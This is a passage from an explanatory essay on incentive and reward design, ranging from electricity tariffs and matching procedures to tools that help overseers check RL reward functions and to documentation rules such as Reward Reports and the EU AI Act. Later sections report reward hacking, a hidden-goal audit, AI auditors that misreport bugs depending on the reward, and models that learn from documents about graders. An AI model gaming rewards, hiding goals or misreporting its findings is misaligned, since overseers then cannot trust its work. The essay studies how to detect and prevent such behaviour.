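One utility had five price steps, from 12 to 31 cents per kWh. Over the next six months, households on its lowest step that had taken the course used 0.36 kWh a day more than households that hadn't. Those on the highest step used 1.2 kWh a day less, which would take about 37 cents a day off their bills. At the other utility, which had two steps, households on the lower step used 0.67 kWh a day more and those on the higher step used 1.92 kWh a day less.

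The most informative result is that people who learned their marginal price was low used more electricity, as expected if they had previously been responding to a higher average price. They did so even though the invitation had presented the course as a way to use less electricity and people who finished it received tips on cutting their bills. If they had simply followed that advice, everybody would have cut back.

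The size of the effect is less certain because households chose whether to take the course, and only about 12 per cent of those invited by the first utility did. Participants had previously used about as much electricity as those who declined, but they may have been more interested in saving it. At the second utility, the two groups' earlier use differed in most months, possibly because of faulty data.

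Kahn and Wolak also compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, which avoids the problem of self-selection. They divided the difference between the two groups by the share who took the course, and this gave larger effects. But this method counts any effect of the invitation itself as an effect of the course. If the letter alone led invited households to use 0.1 kWh a day less, dividing by 0.12 would make the course appear to save 0.83 kWh a day.

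### Explaining a mechanism to the people who use it

Someone applying for a university place may use the matching procedure only once, so they can't learn by trial and error as a household can by comparing its electricity bills at different levels of use. In 2014, Israeli graduate programmes in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank funded and unfunded places in the same programme separately. Funding was prestigious and came with no obligations, so hardly anyone could have had a good reason to prefer an unfunded one.

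In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 applicants' ranked lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had explained in many ways that honest ranking was best, and applicants had plenty of time to learn the rules. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, adds survey evidence of other kinds of misreporting.

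Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make one of these mistakes, but it made no difference to them because they would have gone without a place anyway. Some other applicants did lose funding. Applicants who had read the frequently asked questions were less likely to rank the funded place below the unfunded one, but that may be because careful people are more likely to read them.

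American medical graduates also get clear advice to rank jobs in their true order of preference. Li reports that 17 per cent nevertheless said in a survey that they had not. Only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons, according to Hassidim and colleagues, and the rest mentioned a mistake or something else, such as their family's wishes. But in an experiment that used the same procedure and paid recent participants by results, 23 per cent did not rank the options truthfully.

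A better explanation can improve understanding without changing behaviour much. In Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, people who had learned about the menu understood honest ranking much better than people who had learned almost nothing, but they ranked the prizes honestly only 59 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the others. Honest ranking hardly increased with understanding until people could answer about 75 to 80 per cent of the questions about it correctly. Above that level, most people ranked honestly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An explanation that people only partly understand may therefore seem useless, even if slightly better understanding would have changed what they did.

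The menu explanation also left out how the other participants' rankings determine the menu, which *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) describes. The procedure first matches everyone else, with the institutions making the offers. The applicant's menu is then the institutions that would prefer the applicant to whomever they got. Gonczarowski and colleagues taught people this full version, but those people understood honest ranking hardly better than people who had learned almost nothing.

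So participants did best with a short statement that they had to take on trust, and such statements are sometimes wrong. Li notes that when Google began to sell advertising by auction, it wrongly told bidders that they had no reason to bid less than their true value, apparently by honest mistake. Someone has to check the statement before participants can safely rely on it, and the checker needs the full procedure or a proof, such as the certified limits on what a bidder can gain by lying.

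### Scoring a reward against a person's judgement

An engineer choosing a reward function needs something like the slider in the electricity course, but she also has to know which behaviours to look at. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for a reward function that doesn't require her to know the correct one. She or an expert in the task compares pairs of behaviours and says which is better. The reward function also ranks each pair, by expected return. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how well the rankings agree:

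$$\text{score}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X* is the number of pairs that only the reward treats as equal, and *Y* is the number that only the person treats as equal. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return from staying parked. Suppose a person ranks these four options in order of expected return, except that she would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs, so the score is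 (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the engineer raises the penalty for a crash above 90, the rankings match on all six pairs and the score is 1.

The score depends on which behaviours the person compares. If the person had left out the car that crashes one time in ten, the original reward would have scored a perfect 1, because it ranks a safe trip above staying parked and staying parked above a guaranteed crash. The flawed reward in the food-and-water grid would also score 1 if every comparison between standing at the water and fetching food came from a map where the food and water are close together.

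Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners on the same kind of food-and-water task. Participants chose between two finished reward functions. With the score, their rate of choosing one that led to good behaviour rose by 41 per cent, and they found the work easier. Nine of the 11 preferred having the score to seeing the reward functions alone.

Designing a reward from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's preference for each pair. Whenever they changed a weight, they also saw the return their reward gave each clip. Six also saw the score.

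The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. Agents landed on target 63 per cent of the time with rewards from the six participants who had worked with the score, and 20 per cent of the time with rewards from the five who had worked without it. The difference is statistically significant by a one-sided test, but the groups are tiny. The average and standard error for the group of five imply that nearly all of its successes came from one participant, whose reward worked almost every time.

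Both groups had the information needed to count agreements and disagreements, so the benefit apparently came from being given the total. This is encouraging for designers of tools for overseers, because the counting is easy to automate. People still needed 44 adjustments on average with the score, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a way for a computer to learn a reward that maximises a close approximation of the score. This saves the designer time, but the learned reward is only as good as the comparisons the score is based on.

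### Finding the situations where a reward fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method in which the robot chooses the test situations. The method extends inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot keeps a list of rewards the designer might have meant and looks for a situation in which her revision would narrow the list most. She sees how her current reward performs there and revises it, and the process repeats.

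The value of testing a situation *M* is the expected fall in uncertainty about the true reward *w*:

$$\text{value}(M)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(w\mid\text{designer's answer in }M)\big]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the food-and-water grid, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the designer meant her four numbers literally and that she meant "1 when fed, 0 when hungry". Its uncertainty is one bit. On the near map, making trips to the food is best under both rewards, so testing there would not reduce the uncertainty. On the far map, standing at the water is best under one reward and making trips is best under the other, so a clear answer from the designer would remove the whole bit. The method would therefore show her the far map, which some participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment may never have seen.

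He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane among other vehicles and obstacles. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found harder test situations and improved the reward in fewer rounds. But it needs a simulator, and it works best if the situations available for testing include everything the car will meet on the road. It also searches for situations where the rewards on its list lead to different behaviour. If all of them leave out something important, such as passenger comfort, they may lead to the same wrong behaviour in every situation.

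The method assumes that the designer can recognise bad behaviour when she sees it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested a similar ability in 280 people recruited online. An agent moved around a board, avoiding lava and collecting coloured balls, some of which reduced its score. Participants corrected its moves and then decided whether to accept an updated agent that matched their corrections more closely. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse.

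One group watched the old and new agents side by side on the board where the group had just given corrections. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, only 42 per cent of this group's choices were right, which is worse than chance. Another group watched the two agents on the board where the agents' scores differed most, and 73 per cent of its choices were right. Yet the first group was just as satisfied with the demonstrations, and felt more strongly that they showed how its corrections had changed the agent. Overseers' opinions of a preview are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them.

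In the successful previews, the researchers chose the board by using the correct scoring rule, which overseers often don't have. An overseer who is unsure whether a reward measures the right thing can't use that reward to pick the most revealing example. The board with the largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but the preview would show only the loss. That may still be the right board to show an overseer who is worried about rare disasters.

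### Can AI systems search for exploits?

An overseer can search for exploits before anyone has an example of one, by giving an AI system the scheme's rules and asking it to earn as much as possible in ways the overseer wouldn't want. The overseer could then recognise exploits instead of having to imagine them, which is harder. Even novices recognised exploits well in Rani and colleagues' experiment.

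Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that automated searches find things people miss. The audit by Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had not been tracking. The search by You and colleagues found about 70 times as much regret in one learned auction as the usual test had. But in Anthropic's exercise with a hidden goal, even teams of AI auditors working in parallel failed more than half the time.

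If the search produces an exploit, the overseer can run it to see whether it works, without having to trust the system that found it. If the search produces nothing, she has to trust that the simulator allows the actions the real agent could take, that the system searched hard, and that it reported what it found. Even a successful search doesn't help if people dismiss its findings, as Anthropic's reviewers did with correct warnings about faulty training environments.

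An AI system that searches for exploits needs a reward too, which brings back the problem of foreseeing what a reward will encourage. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, models passed faulty programs when the reward for proving a bug was too small, and some reported bugs in sound programs when it was large. An overseer who rewards an AI auditor for each exploit might get many false alarms, and one who rewards clean reports might get them even when exploits exist.

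Running two searches separately gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose one finds 20 exploits and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found half of the exploits that the first did, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 30 in all. Together the searches found 25, leaving about five. This works only if the searches are independent. Two copies of the same model are likely to find and miss the same exploits, and that overlap would make the estimate much too low.

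### What a document can tell an auditor

An outside auditor may have no access to the system and have to rely on documents. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document for systems that learn from rewards. A Reward Report would describe what the system optimises, how its developers measure performance, how it might fail and who has a stake in it. Developers would also record which alternatives they rejected and why.

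A Reward Report would describe the problem that developers set a system to solve, whereas other standard documents describe a trained model or a dataset. The developers would start writing it before deployment, and it would include a log of changes and a list of events that require a new review. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a system that learns from feedback can change its surroundings, so a test passed at the start may not stay valid.

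A list of such events could have helped in Northern Ireland, where officials kept relying on an out-of-date reason for having only one rate. If the original decision had required a review whenever the tariff or the fuel price changed, someone would have had to compare the two again. But the department was short of people who could do the comparison.

The European Union has made part of this idea law. Annex IV of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to explain in their technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter. They must prepare the documentation before putting a system on the market and keep it up to date. They don't have to publish it, but authorities can ask to see it.

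The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as choosing between job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need safety checks under other EU laws.

The Annex doesn't specify how precisely a developer must describe the aim. The customer-support agent from the earlier example shows how much depends on this. (A real support agent would not necessarily count as high-risk.)

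| What the developer documents | What an auditor could work out | What the auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "Resolves customers' problems efficiently" | What the developer wants | The rule that determines the reward |
| 10 points per ticket closed, minus 30 if reopened | Closing a ticket hastily earns points on average unless more than a third of customers come back | How long each kind of work takes, and how many tickets are waiting |
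| The rule, working times and queue lengths | Rushing earns more than careful work when the queue is long | Whether the trained agent rushes, and whether it can discourage customers from coming back |

Even complete and honest documentation of a reward can be wrong or fail to reveal its effects. A technical error let models' written reasoning into Anthropic's reward calculation, but anyone documenting the reward at the time would have described the intention to keep it out. OpenAI's staff could have accurately described their reward for a playful personality without mentioning goblins. To learn what a system was actually rewarded for, an auditor needs samples of the inputs to the reward calculation and the resulting scores.

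A document still helps hold people to account. If a developer writes that a system optimises for solving customers' problems, but the rule rewards closed tickets, the auditor can point out the mismatch. The developer also can't easily change the aim later and pretend it was always the same.

### Does disclosure help the agent cheat?

An overseer who publishes more about a scheme may make it easier to exploit. Schools that know which questions will be on an exam can teach only those. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer study an employer who deliberately leaves a worker unsure how much each of two tasks counts toward his pay. The worker privately knows which task is easier for him, and if he also knew exactly how much each counted, he could concentrate on whichever suited him best. The uncertainty gives him a reason to do some of both.

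For example, a caretaker has eight hours for repairs and inspections, and would need $1 more to do an hour of inspections than an hour of repairs, because inspections take more effort. After he finishes, his employer tosses a coin to choose one of the tasks and pays $20 for each hour he spent on it. If he does only repairs, he earns either $160 or nothing. If he divides his time equally, he earns $80 for certain. The average pay is the same, and doing only repairs saves him effort worth $4, but most people would give up $4 to avoid that gamble.

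Ederer, Holden and Meyer show that opaque incentive schemes produce more balanced work than open ones but expose the worker to more risk for a given amount of effort. Opaque schemes tend to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done and the worker strongly dislikes risk and only slightly prefers one task to the other.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to reinforcement learning. A system trained to maximise its expected return isn't risk-averse, so it would take the $4 and do only repairs. An engineer could make it cautious by rewarding the square root of the pay, which gives 8.9 for the equal split and an average of 6.3 for repairs alone. But an engineer who can measure both tasks could base the reward on whichever got less time and wouldn't need the coin or the secret.

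The usual reply to the objection is that the employer can keep the details from workers and still show them to an auditor or regulator. Annex IV works roughly like this, since the documentation goes to the authorities and not to the public. But fewer people can then check it. In Northern Ireland the officials had all the documents and missed the problem, while installers, a manufacturer and Janette O'Hagan saw parts of it from outside. Gilbert and colleagues want civil society organisations to be able to use Reward Reports partly for this reason.

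With AI systems, it is also harder to show overseers a reward function while hiding it from the agent. During training, the agent repeatedly receives the function's scores, so it can learn what is rewarded without reading the formula, and keeping the formula confidential at this stage hides it only from people. OpenAI's models, for example, learned that goblins earned high scores before anyone at the company knew.

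Secrecy is more useful for tests that play no part in training. Developers have good reason not to publish the exact questions, because models could then be trained on them. But text about tests and graders can also end up in later models' training data. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour just by training them on invented documents about what graders reward, and a published report on a company's real graders might have a similar effect. An auditor who asks an AI system to analyse a confidential scheme may also be revealing it to a model closely related to the agent that the scheme is meant to control.

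Leaks matter more when agents share what they know. One heating installer's leaflets reached hundreds of customers, and a developer can make any number of copies of a model that has found an exploit. An overseer can test in advance how much a scheme depends on secrecy by giving the full rules to only one of two copies of the agent. If the informed copy behaves worse, the scheme will stop working when the others learn the rules.
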